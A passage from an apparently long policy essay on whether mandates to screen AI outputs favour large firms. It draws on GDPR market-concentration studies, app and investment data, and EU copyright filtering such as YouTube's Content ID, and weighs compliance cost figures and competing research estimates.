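O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI agents to probe models for weaknesses, run safety evaluations, monitor for incidents, write transparency reports, follow changes in the law, train staff and correspond with regulators. A ten-person start-up could then buy software to do much of what a large company's legal and safety departments do. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) goes further and predicts that the marginal cost of compliance will fall towards zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect larger costs to remain than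 Ohm does, and point out that a law in force today cannot rely on tools that arrive later.

They therefore propose "automatability triggers", clauses that keep a law from taking effect until software can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a bill against the unauthorised export of models that would greatly help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. At present, finding out whether a model is that dangerous relies heavily on human experts, which a large firm can manage and a small one may not. The bill would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed which

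- wrongly flags no more than 1 per cent of models and wrongly clears no more than 1 per cent;
- costs no more than $10,000 per model;
- is available to every regulated firm on fair and non-discriminatory terms; and
- produces a summary that a person can easily check.

A size threshold ensures only that the firms paying for compliance are rich, whereas a trigger is meant to cap the cost for every regulated firm. O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that the law could presume that a firm properly using an approved tool had complied, unless an authority showed otherwise. That would reduce a start-up's uncertainty under a duty of result.

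Cheaper compliance would narrow the gap between small and large firms without closing it. In the invented example of a €2 million screening system, a firm with a billion requests a year pays 0.25 cents per request and a firm with ten million pays about 20 cents. If AI cuts the fixed cost by 90 per cent, the large firm pays 0.07 cents and the small firm 2.05 cents. The small firm still pays 29 times as much, but a 2-cent difference matters little to a customer paying 50 cents for an edited picture.

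The sample trigger would need much stricter limits on errors before it suited output screening. A 1 per cent error rate may be tolerable in a tool that examines each model once, but a classifier examines every request. If a service received a million requests a day, 100 of which would produce prohibited images, a classifier with that error rate would block 99 of those and about 10,000 permitted requests. If 2 per cent of the wrongly blocked requests led to appeals, and each appeal took five minutes, staff would spend nearly 17 hours a day on them. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that automation cannot remove the cost of tasks that need human input, or of compulsory waiting periods. But appeals are mostly a running cost, so they favour large firms less than a fixed cost of the same size would.

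The forecast of lower costs also assumes that the level of regulation will stay constant. The EU ban measures safeguards against the state of the art, so when AI makes today's classifier cheap, authorities may start to expect a better one. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, agree that AI systems will realistically comply only through algorithms that run throughout their life cycle, but they say researchers have not yet specified how this should work.

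Small firms would also depend on whoever sells the tools. O'Keefe and Frazier warn that prices could be high if there are only a few vendors, and suggest that regulators might approve tools only where several suppliers exist. The largest AI developers are obvious candidates to supply the tools, so a start-up might have to buy its compliance software from a competitor.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a trigger can also fire too late, if a dangerous capability arrives before there is a cheap test for it. The risk is smaller for nudity, because firms can already buy classifiers that detect it.

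### Compute, capital, data and distribution

The other defence of mandates, which would hold even if screening stayed expensive, is that competition authorities have mostly focused on other threats to competition in AI. In July 2024 the European Commission, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement on generative AI. They warned about control over chips, computing power, data and expertise, large digital firms extending their existing market power into AI, and partnerships between the leading companies. Earlier that year the UK authority had counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

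Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Training is an enormous fixed cost, and a firm with more customers can spread it further. Critics of mandates make the same argument about the cost of screening, which is much smaller. A $2 million screening system would add 2 per cent to a $100 million training bill.

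Vipra and Korinek wanted competition authorities to stop a monopoly in models from spreading to the businesses that use them. They also wanted regulators to set safety and other quality standards for the most capable models, because the market would be too concentrated for competition to discipline their makers enough.

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposed remedies that include separating businesses at different levels of the AI supply chain and requiring powerful suppliers to treat customers equally. An equal-treatment rule could also help with screening, because a large developer that sold a classifier would have to offer competitors fair terms.

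Amodei likewise wrote in August that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons that "have nothing to do with regulation", mainly that more computing power makes models more capable. He added that open-weight models help only somewhat, since they shift power towards whoever has the most chips. As the head of a leading laboratory, he has an interest in blaming technology instead of regulation, but the competition authorities do not, and they also put computing power high on their list.

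In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) trace the problem to older markets that the United States never properly regulated. Developers train models on cloud infrastructure with data from the web, social media and data brokers, and reach users through search engines, browsers, app stores and voice assistants. Large technology companies run these markets. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that laws for a few frontier developers may be necessary, but call them "wholly incomplete" as an answer to the wider problems. They want a new expert agency to enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect data.

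Their article also illustrates a drawback of having no settled law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. A start-up would probably have less success in such negotiations, so it may be better off under published rules even if they cost money to follow.

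This literature is mainly about inputs, distribution and market power. Critics can accept its evidence and still reject the inference that screening is a minor cause of concentration. Investors consider total costs, so a €2.5 million screening cost could still stop a start-up that otherwise needs €10 million and has an expected value of €12 million, but would barely affect a frontier developer.

Most entrants don't train frontier models. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model for fashion photographs might need €1 million to launch, and a €2 million screening system would triple its entry cost. Screening costs could therefore reduce the number of firms building products on the largest models, even if computing power explains why few firms build those models.

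Critics also doubt the remedy. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Sacks called a regulatory agency for AI "a DMV for AI", after the US offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues of models awaiting approval. Competition cases are slow too. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the court did not order remedies until September 2025. A mandate can take effect within months, so some firms might close long before a competition remedy could help them.

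Kahn answers Sacks with the example of restaurants. Large chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a restaurant can serve only a limited number of people in one neighbourhood. An AI company can serve customers around the world with one model and one screening system, so it can spread a fixed cost over many more customers.

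### Where the two sides part

Much of the dispute turns on five questions that evidence could help to answer.

- How large is the fixed cost of screening beside a firm's other entry costs? Estimates vary even for simpler duties. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* asked three language models how many hours a company would need in its first year to comply with a proposed federal reporting rule. They estimated between 280 and 1,140, against an official figure of 333. AEI infers that officials underestimate costs, but the models were guessing too.
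- Did earlier mandates concentrate their markets? Critics predict that small firms left or never entered, and defenders that other causes mattered more. Data protection law, copyright filtering, platform moderation and China's rules for generative AI offer evidence.
- Do exemptions work? Amodei relies on them to protect small developers, while Sacks expects a low compute threshold to catch many of those developers in time.
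- Can open-weight developers comply? Amodei opposes banning open-weight models, and acknowledged that a ban on Chinese ones would shield American laboratories from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A screening duty that such developers could not meet might have a similar effect.
- Would fewer people be able to do safety work? Independent researchers often need to provoke the outputs that a classifier blocks. A large developer can switch off the classifier for its own staff, while outsiders would need its permission or a legal right of access.

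## What data protection law did to competition

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 25 May 2018, governs how firms collect, use and share personal data. Like the EU ban on intimate images, it applies to small firms as well as large ones, leaves each firm to judge how much protection is enough, ties its maximum fines to worldwide turnover, and holds businesses responsible for some of what their suppliers do. It does not mandate screening, but economists have studied it closely, so it offers a good test of the critics' prediction that compliance costs, cautious customers and hesitant investors will favour the largest firms.

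### The week after enforcement began

Most websites use software from outside suppliers for tasks such as placing advertisements, counting visitors and hosting videos. When a page loads, the reader's browser contacts each supplier's servers and often sends a cookie, a small file that identifies the browser and that the GDPR treats as personal data. Anyone with the right tool can record these contacts, so researchers can see which suppliers a site uses without asking its owner.

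Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, counted the suppliers used by more than 27,000 sites, drawn from the 2,000 most visited in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They scanned the home pages 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France. The average site used 14.5 suppliers just before the GDPR deadline and 12.4 a week later, a fall of about 15 per cent. Three quarters of the fall came within days of the deadline.

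The market became more concentrated because sites mostly kept the biggest suppliers when they cut back. If every supplier had lost 15 per cent of its sites, market shares would have stayed the same. Johnson and colleagues calculated each supplier's share from the number of sites it served, and found that the concentration index rose from 146 to 171, or 17 per cent. The final journal article, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), reports the same figures.

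They also looked at sites that had used both the market leader and a rival, then dropped one. The last column of the table shows how often those sites kept the leader.

| Type of supplier | Index after 1 week | Index after 27 weeks | Leader | Site kept the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% | Google | 98.9% |
| Hosting | +2.3% | −1.5% | Google | 74.3% |
| Audience measurement | +5.8% | −0.2% | Google | 93.5% |
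| Social media | +3.8% | −3.6% | Facebook | 87.2% |
| All suppliers | +17.3% | +0.6% | – | – |

An index of 171 is very low, but it counts each of Google's services as a separate supplier. Together those services accounted for 28.8 per cent of all links between sites and suppliers before the deadline and 31.9 per cent a week later. If Google counts as one firm, these shares imply an index of roughly 860 before and 1,050 after, both well below the US merger guidelines' threshold of 1,800. The index for audience measurement, however, was already above 4,000 and rose by another 239 points.

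Without Google and Facebook, the index fell by 6 per cent. Medium-sized suppliers therefore did not gain on small ones, as they would have if size in general had been an advantage. Google and Facebook also lost customers, but proportionally fewer than their rivals. Facebook's share of the sites, for example, fell from 49.8 to 45 per cent.

### Seventeen per cent or two

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller effect in the same market. The study followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, including the year before the deadline, for which Johnson and colleagues had only a single scan. After allowing for existing trends, it estimated that the index rose 16 points, or 1.7 per cent, from about 951. Google's overall share rose 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 per cent.

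Peukert and colleagues counted Google as one firm, but that does not explain the gap between the two studies, because doing the same in the other study increases its figure from 17 to about 22 per cent. The location of their servers and their choice of sites probably explain more. They collected their data from California, so a site that changed only what Europeans saw would have looked unchanged. They also included many sites with no European owner or audience, where contacts with suppliers fell by 2.2 per cent, compared with 7.6 per cent at European sites with European readers. The 17 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to what happened to European visitors on popular sites, and the 1.7 per cent figure to what happened in the world market. Critics of AI mandates who quote only the 17 per cent figure are quoting the high end of the estimates.

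In both studies, the leader gained most in services that use personal data. In Peukert and colleagues' data, Google's share rose by 1.4 percentage points in analytics and 0.4 in advertising, which depend on personal data, and fell in video players and content delivery. Johnson and colleagues found that the index rose by 19.3 per cent among suppliers likely to use personal data and by 5.6 per cent among the rest. Sites seem to have turned to the leader most where a mistake could lead to a fine.

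Other events in 2018 could have affected these results. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of Facebook users' data, broke in March, and Apple and Firefox restricted tracking cookies in the autumn. But Peukert and colleagues found that contacts with Facebook fell much more sharply after the GDPR deadline than after the scandal. They also found no significant change at piracy sites, whose owners had little reason to worry about data protection law. The sudden drop in late May is hard to attribute to anything but the GDPR, though changes later in the year are much harder to interpret.

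### The rebound and the fear of fines

By the end of 2018, sites were using as many suppliers as before, and the overall concentration index had returned to its starting level. Advertising was the only one of the four largest categories that was still more concentrated than before, though several much smaller categories were too. Entrenchment means a lasting gain, so most of this market did not show it.

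The recovery may make the law look less damaging than it was, though. Use of suppliers had grown by about 6 per cent in the year before the deadline, so without the GDPR it would probably have ended 2018 higher than it did. Only a third of the links between sites and suppliers that broke in the first week had been restored by December. Most of the recovery came from sites taking on suppliers they had not used before, so a small firm that lost a customer in May had usually not won it back.

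Enforcement was also weak. Regulators criticised the industry's practices but did not fine anyone for them until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. In a 2020 survey, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked staff, money or technical resources.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in an earlier draft of *Privacy & market concentration*, modelled how the fear of a fine could affect concentration. For a site whose only product is advertising space, expected profit is

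(1 − 0.04a) × R − payments to suppliers,

where R is the site's revenue, a is the chance it sees of being caught, and 0.04 is the maximum fine as a share of revenue. If a is one half, the expected fine takes 2 per cent of revenue, like a tax. Whatever a supplier adds to revenue is then worth 2 per cent less to the site, while the supplier's own costs are unchanged. Suppliers with the highest costs, which have the smallest shares in the model, lose their business first. So concentration rises with a, and falls again if sites stop expecting fines. The model assumes that every supplier exposes a site to the same risk. If sites think that unknown suppliers are riskier, the leaders should gain more.

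Later events fit this account. In autumn 2020 the advertising industry introduced a stricter consent standard, and in spring 2021 the French regulator set a deadline for sites to comply with its rules. Johnson and colleagues found that both times, sites cut suppliers and concentration rose. A screening mandate could likewise seem harmless to competition in its first year, while national authorities are still getting organised, and have a larger effect once they start issuing fines.

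Sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many suppliers after the GDPR as sites with a large share, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the fine depends on worldwide revenue. A site that earns 5 per cent of its revenue in the EU risks losing up to 80 per cent of a year's European revenue, whereas one that earns 90 per cent there risks less than 5 per cent. Under the AI Act, where the maximum fine is 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, a small American developer that makes 5 per cent of its sales in the EU would risk losing more than a full year's European sales. Such a firm might decide not to serve Europe, which would leave European customers with fewer alternatives to the largest developers.

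### Apps that left and apps that never arrived

A concentration index doesn't count firms that never opened. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tried to measure that loss by tracking 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019. At the end of 2017, 2.8 million apps were available. That number fell by almost a third within a year, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47 per cent.

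A new cost affects existing and planned apps differently because developers know how many people use an existing app but have to guess how many will use a new one. The existing apps it drives out are mostly ones that few people want. If developers could predict success perfectly, a higher entry cost would eliminate only the new apps that were going to fail, but if success were pure chance, halving the number of new apps would also halve the number of hits.

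The evidence suggests that the losses were closer to random, because the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the study, reports that the number of successful newcomers fell by more than 40 per cent. Janßen and colleagues used a model of the market to estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by about 32 per cent. The missing apps would have included some serious competitors, which is what matters most for the dispute over AI.

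But the GDPR may not have caused all of this. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was removing many apps from its store at the time. In December 2017 it announced that apps would have to work with recent versions of Android, and it had also begun removing apps that lacked a required privacy policy. The decline started in late March 2018, two months before the GDPR deadline, when more than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store had no comparable fall. Europe also brought in less than 18 per cent of the Play Store's revenue, so a European law was unlikely to have made a third of the world's Android apps close.

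This objection is strong against the figure for apps that left but weaker against the figure for new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that entry also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clear-out could not have affected. Entry on both stores began to fall before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law, but entry might have fallen anyway as the stores matured. The law covers any developer with European users, so there was no unaffected group of apps to compare against.

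Their survey of 650 German developers suggests a real but smaller effect. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app but decided not to launch it. The survey could not reach developers who had already left the business, so it may understate the damage. Still, German developers were among the most exposed to the law, and their answers make it hard to believe that the GDPR alone removed a third of all apps.

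### Investment, profits and the cost of data

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in Europe with investment in the United States and the rest of the world, and found in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021) that European ventures made fewer deals and raised less money after the GDPR took effect. The trade publication AdExchanger, in *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR*, put the relative fall in investment at 36 per cent. Investment fell most for new ventures, those that relied on data and those that sold to consumers. The EU's ban would affect many AI start-ups that fit all three descriptions.

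The fall is measured relative to other regions, so it may overstate Europe's loss. If an investor moves €10 million from a Berlin start-up to one in Boston, Europe loses €10 million but the gap between the regions grows by €20 million. The study also covers only a short period after the law took effect.

A follow-up study suggests that the type of investment changed too. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that established American investors became less likely to lead funding rounds for European ventures or to finance them alone. A lead investor examines the company and organises the other backers, so a start-up without one loses advice and contacts as well as money.

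The effect on profits also differed by firm size. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared companies that were more and less exposed to EU markets, before and after 2018. Profits at exposed companies fell by about 8 per cent and sales by about 2 per cent. The fall in profits was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while large ones were relatively unaffected. This evidence is closer to what critics of AI mandates predict than the website studies are, because it covers the firms' own results rather than their suppliers' market shares. But a small firm that earns less may still stay in the market and compete.

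In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Mert Demirer and colleagues used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. They found that European firms came to store 26 per cent less data than comparable American firms and to process 15 per cent less. They estimate that the GDPR had the same effect as a 20 per cent increase in the cost of data. This is a running cost, so large firms can't spread it over more customers, although they may be able to reduce it through negotiation or engineering.

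These studies can show who the GDPR harmed, but not whether it was worthwhile overall, because none of them puts a value on privacy. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a literature review, concludes that most studies find harm to firms and that some also find objective improvements in privacy. For example, Peukert and colleagues found a lasting fall in the use of third-party cookies. If the GDPR drove out apps that made their money by selling location data, some of the lost business was an intended result, as the closure of a nudification site would be under the AI ban.

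### Consent that one large firm can collect once

The GDPR could favour large firms in three main ways: through consent, fixed costs and the choices of business customers. The argument about consent came first, in *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (2015), where the economists James Campbell, Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker modelled competition between a general firm that offers many services and specialists that each offer one. Asking for consent takes some of the user's time and attention, whichever firm asks.

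Suppose a user finds reading and accepting a consent request as unwelcome as losing €1, and values news, email and video at 80 cents each. A general firm can ask once for all three, so the user accepts, gaining €2.40 for €1 of bother. Three specialists must each ask separately, and the user turns them all down. The user would refuse even a better specialist service worth 95 cents. A specialist that charged for its service could cut the price to make up for the bother, but a free service funded by advertising has no price to cut. Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker therefore expected the harm to be greatest on the advertising-funded internet.

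Peukert and colleagues think this helped Google, since most people use at least one of its products and one consent can cover many of them. Johnson and colleagues tested the idea by comparing sites with and without a consent tool. The index rose by 25 points in both groups, so consent does not seem to have caused the increase. But this was a weak test of the theory, because users rarely had the chance to favour a familiar name. Most sites contacted their suppliers before the visitor had agreed to anything, and a survey of 1,000 popular European sites found none that listed its suppliers on the first screen.

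Output screening would rarely work this way, because a provider does not need the user's permission to check a picture. The exception is a system intended for intimate images of real people, which under the EU ban should collect consent from the person shown. A platform that had already verified millions of identities could collect that consent more easily than a start-up, but few AI companies want to offer such a system.

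### Fixed costs

*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (2020), an early version of the study by Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, cites industry estimates that complying with the GDPR cost the 350 largest listed British companies $1.1 billion, or about $3 million each, and the 500 largest American ones $7.8 billion, or about $16 million each. Small firms spent less, but they had far less revenue to cover it. In the German survey, 85 per cent of developers complained of administrative burdens and 36 per cent said they did not know the details of the law well enough.

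These costs did little to concentrate the market for website suppliers. They would have done so by making small suppliers close or withdraw from Europe, but the largest supplier that disappeared completely from sites with mostly European visitors had served only 101 of them. Over the rest of 2018, new suppliers gained almost exactly as much business as departing ones gave up. The apps market better supports the fixed-cost argument, because many apps earn so little that even a few days of legal work can make them not worth launching.

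A screening mandate would also impose fixed costs, and they would probably matter most to the same kind of firm, one with a cheap product and uncertain demand. But AI developers could avoid more of these costs. To comply with the GDPR, a firm had to find out what personal data it held, where it kept them and who had access, and it had to do much of that work in-house. An AI developer can rent a nudity classifier and pay by the request.

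When a rule leads firms to rent compliance tools, it creates a market for specialists, and one or two of them may end up with most of the sales. Websites' use of privacy-compliance suppliers more than doubled in 2018, from a very low base, and Johnson and colleagues found that the concentration index for that category rose from about 3,800 to 6,000. Their list of suppliers predated the GDPR and left out firms that entered later, so the true rise in concentration was probably smaller.

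### Customers who drop small suppliers

Business customers' choices best explain the website results. Under the GDPR, a site can be jointly responsible for what its suppliers do with visitors' data, and it usually can't check what they do with it. Choosing Google is a way to manage that risk, because Google has the lawyers to defend its practices and is a more obvious target for regulators. Sites may also have kept Google because its product was better. Johnson and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations, and they did not observe prices or quality.

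This effect of the GDPR is the one most likely to recur with AI. The AI Act makes the seller of an image editor responsible for the editor's output even when another firm built the model, so the seller has the same reason as a website to prefer a supplier with a long record of compliance. Peukert and colleagues add that sharing data within one firm became less risky than sharing it between firms. A developer that trains the model, hosts it and sells the app would have a similar advantage under a screening mandate because it would not have to rely on another firm's safeguards.

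The effect might last longer for AI models than it did on the web. A site with 14 suppliers could drop one in an afternoon and add another a few months later. An app usually depends on one or two models, and replacing one means testing the product again. Few customers would switch models in the week a mandate took effect, but a start-up that wasn't chosen at the outset might wait years for another chance.

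However, an app's owner can inspect the finished picture, while a website's owner cannot see what a supplier does with visitors' data. The app's owner can therefore buy a model from a small developer, run someone else's classifier on the output, and measure how often prohibited images get through. The GDPR also gave firms a reason to use fewer suppliers by requiring them to limit the data they shared, which a screening mandate does not do. If regulators accepted such tests as evidence of adequate safeguards, regardless of who trained the model, customers would have less reason to avoid small developers.

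## What copyright filtering did to competing platforms

Unlike the GDPR, European copyright law requires firms to check content. Since 2021, platforms such as YouTube and SoundCloud have had to make best efforts to keep certain works out of user uploads, which in practice usually means running a filter. The filter checks uploads instead of AI output, but the competitive problem is similar. One large firm had built its own system years before the law, and smaller rivals had to build or rent something comparable.

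### How Content ID works

In 2007 the media company Viacom sued YouTube, which Google owns, for $1 billion over clips users had uploaded. At the time, the law generally required platforms to remove infringing material only after a rightsholder reported it. YouTube went further and launched Content ID, a system that looks for copyrighted material without waiting for a report. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, explains how Content ID handles music.

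A record label sends YouTube a reference file, usually the recording itself, and lists the countries where it owns the rights. Software reduces the recording to a fingerprint, a compact description of its sound that still matches if someone changes the file format. When a user uploads a video, the software fingerprints the soundtrack and searches the reference files for a match. If no recording matches, the software compares melodies, which can reveal a cover version. A match produces a claim, and the system then blocks the video, tracks its audience, or takes the advertising revenue, depending on what the label chose in advance.

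YouTube's Content ID is a licensing business as well as a filter. Rightsholders choose to collect revenue in over 90 per cent of claims, and YouTube had paid them more than $12 billion by December 2024.

The development costs that both sides quote come from Google. Google's piracy report (2016) put YouTube's investment in Content ID at more than $60 million. In *Protecting what we love about the internet*, Google's head of copyright, Manara (2018), raised the figure to more than $100 million, including staff and computing. Both are totals since the system began, as VentureBeat noted, so the second averages about $9 million a year. YouTube has since reported spending "hundreds of millions of dollars", but that figure covers developing and operating all its copyright tools. None of these figures is the cost of complying with the European law, which did not exist when YouTube built the system.

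### Article 17 and its lighter regime

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive applies to services whose main purposes include giving the public access to large amounts of protected material that users upload, and that organise and promote this material for profit. The directive excludes non-profit encyclopaedias, platforms for open-source software and online marketplaces, among others. A platform covered by Article 17 is liable for its users' unlicensed uploads unless it has

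- made best efforts to obtain a licence;
- made best efforts, by high industry standards, to keep out works that rightsholders have identified to it; and
- removed works promptly on notice, and made best efforts to stop them from coming back.

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that platforms with large numbers of uploads have no real alternative to automatic recognition tools, although Article 17 doesn't mention filters. Article 17 also requires platforms to run a complaints procedure in which people review decisions to remove or block an upload.

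A service has lighter duties during its first three years in the EU, as long as its annual turnover stays below €10 million. If it attracts more than 5 million visitors a month, one of the waived duties applies again.

| Service | Seek licences | Remove on notice | Keep removed works from returning | Keep out works identified in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, low turnover, up to 5 million monthly visitors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
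| New, low turnover, more than 5 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| All others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A video site that earns only €1 million a year still loses this protection in its fourth year. Under the directive, however, what counts as best efforts depends partly on the service's size and audience and on the cost of suitable tools.

### Four cents a song

While legislators debated the directive, the two sides disagreed about the price of a filter. On 19 June 2017 Andrus Ansip, the European commissioner responsible for digital policy, told a parliamentary committee that a third-party filter cost "400, 500 bucks" to identify 10,000 songs. CopyBuzz's *There are some things money can’t buy*, a post by a coalition campaigning against the proposal, replied that the Commission's own impact assessment gave a starting price of €900 a month.

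A year later, the consulting firm Analysys Mason published a far higher figure. Gann and Abecassis (2018) calculated in *The Impact of a Content Filtering Mandate on Online Service Providers* that a hypothetical start-up would pay €240,000 a month. The lobby group Allied for Startups commissioned the study, and Google contributed funding, which according to the study did not affect its content.

The two figures imply almost the same unit price. Ansip's works out at 4 to 5 cents a song, and Gann and Abecassis assumed €0.04 per check. The difference is in volume, because Ansip was describing a service that checks 10,000 songs, while Gann and Abecassis assumed one with 3 million users who each upload two files a month, or 6 million checks a month.

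Gann and Abecassis took their figure from the price list of Audible Magic, an American company that rents out a filter for music, film and television. It charged $2,500 for set-up and $1,000 a month for up to 10,000 checks. For up to 50,000 checks, the monthly fee was $2,382 for music or $1,602 for film and television. A customer using its full allowance paid 10 cents per check on the smaller plan, and about 5 cents for music or 3 cents for film and television on the larger one. Ansip's figure was about half the list price for 10,000 songs. Gann and Abecassis applied roughly the price for 50,000 checks to a service making 120 times as many.

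Large customers almost certainly paid much less than €0.04 per request. Audible Magic's chief executive, Ikezoye (2019), told the Commission that the company handled more than 3 billion requests a month. At that rate, its customers would have paid over €1.4 billion a year, roughly half of what YouTube had paid rightsholders through Content ID in eleven years. Ikezoye said fees depended on the number of files and some customers paid a few hundred euros a month. *The Limits of Filtering*, a 2017 study quoted by CopyBuzz, cites a survey that put licence fees alone at $10,000 to $25,000 a month for medium-sized file-hosting companies.

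Whether a platform can afford such fees depends on what it earns from each upload. Gann and Abecassis assumed monthly revenue of €2 per user, so filtering took 4 per cent of the start-up's revenue. But the company behind Snapchat earned only €0.58 per European user in a quarter in late 2017. At that rate, the start-up would take in €580,000 a month and spend 41 per cent of it on filtering. Even at a much lower unit price, filtering would take the largest share of revenue from a free service with many uploads and little advertising.

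Renting a filter replaces most of the fixed cost with a running cost, although the volume discount still favours large platforms. Ikezoye said programmers needed minutes or hours to connect a platform to the service, whereas *The Limits of Filtering* called the integration a substantial task. Ikezoye was selling the product and CopyBuzz was campaigning against the law, so both had reasons to choose examples that suited them. For a small service, building a filter cost far more than renting one. According to CopyBuzz, SoundCloud spent over €5 million building its own filter and needed seven full-time employees to maintain it.

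Some platforms could not rent a filter for the material they hosted. Gann and Abecassis found no filter for 3D-printing designs, software code or text, and no central database of copyrighted images. Shapeways, a marketplace for 3D-printed objects, received several thousand removal requests a year, and its staff reviewed each one.

Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield surveyed and interviewed online services for *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2017) and found that many small services received few enough takedown notices for a person to read them all. Some of the largest services had added filters and other measures that the law didn't require, and smaller services worried that rightsholders would come to expect the same from them. For a service with a few hundred notices a year, a filter could cost more than the staff time it saved.

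### After the national laws took effect

Member states had until 7 June 2021 to put Article 17 into national law. No published study measures its effect on competition, so nobody knows how many platforms closed, left Europe or never launched because of it, or how it changed market shares.

The law is harder to study than the GDPR. Researchers could see from outside which suppliers a website used, but they can't see a copyright filter that runs on the platform's own servers. The law also had no single starting date, because some countries were years late in implementing it. YouTube and several competitors had been filtering long before 2021, so comparing them before and after the law would reveal little about the effect of filtering.

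Official reviews have not filled the gap. The European Commission delayed its assessment of the lighter regime because some countries had not fully adopted the directive by June 2024. It then relied on targeted consultations with governments and interested parties. The directive scheduled a full review of Article 17 for no earlier than 7 June 2026.

Platforms can rent copyright filters, at least for music and video, which partly contradicts the most pessimistic forecasts. In *On Upload-Filters and other Competitive Advantages for Big Tech Companies*, Spoerri (2019) warned that smaller platforms might have no access to filters and that the market could become more concentrated. Audible Magic lists Facebook, Twitch, Dailymotion, SoundCloud and Vimeo as customers in its *Copyright Compliance for UGC Platforms*, and it offers the service to small companies too. The French broadcasting archive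 INA and the American company Gracenote have sold competing products.

But Audible Magic's page gives no prices, so it doesn't show whether platforms can afford a filter. Many of the customers it lists signed up before the law took effect, so the list can't show how many platforms rented a filter because of Article 17. The list also includes only platforms that stayed in business.

Investors' reluctance to fund platforms could have done harm that a list of customers would not show. CopyBuzz cites a 2014 survey in which 60 per cent of investors said they would be uncomfortable backing businesses that had to filter uploads by law. That supports the critics' argument about hesitant investors, but the investors gave these answers before the law existed.

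### What the disputes reveal about errors

YouTube publishes the best regular figures on how a large filter performs. In 2025 Content ID made 2.5 billion claims, and uploaders disputed 12.8 million (0.51 per cent), according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders won 67 per cent of those disputes. In the first half of 2021, before most countries had applied Article 17, uploaders disputed 3.7 million claims and won 60 per cent of the disputes, according to Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* (2021).

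The 2025 figures mean that uploaders overturned about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35 per cent of the total. This is not the filter's error rate, because an uploader wins if the claimant withdraws or fails to answer within 30 days, so some of the overturned claims may have been valid. Wrongful claims that were never disputed probably far outnumber these, because most people who lose a lawful upload never complain. Wolters Kluwer cites Urban, Karaganis and Schofield on this point.

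Arnórsson and colleagues tested Content ID by uploading 790 videos of classical works whose copyright had expired, using freely licensed recordings that YouTube's own rules exclude from the system. Content ID claimed 45 per cent of the videos. It identified the right composition in 93 per cent of those claims, but matched the wrong recording in all of them. The rate of mistaken claims would be much lower for ordinary uploads, because many orchestras record the same classical piece, which made these videos unusually likely to confuse the system.

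They also uploaded extracts from 4,000 copyrighted recordings. The system named the right work in 98 per cent of its claims but made no claim on 45 per cent of the recordings. It claimed about 90 per cent of music from the three major record companies and only about half of the rest. Some smaller labels may have chosen not to take part, but the gap suggests that what a filter catches depends heavily on whose files are in its database.

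### What the owner of the filter controls

Content ID gives YouTube advantages that a rival would not gain just by complying with Article 17. Most of them come from its reference files, agreements with rightsholders and rules for claims, which YouTube had in place before the law.

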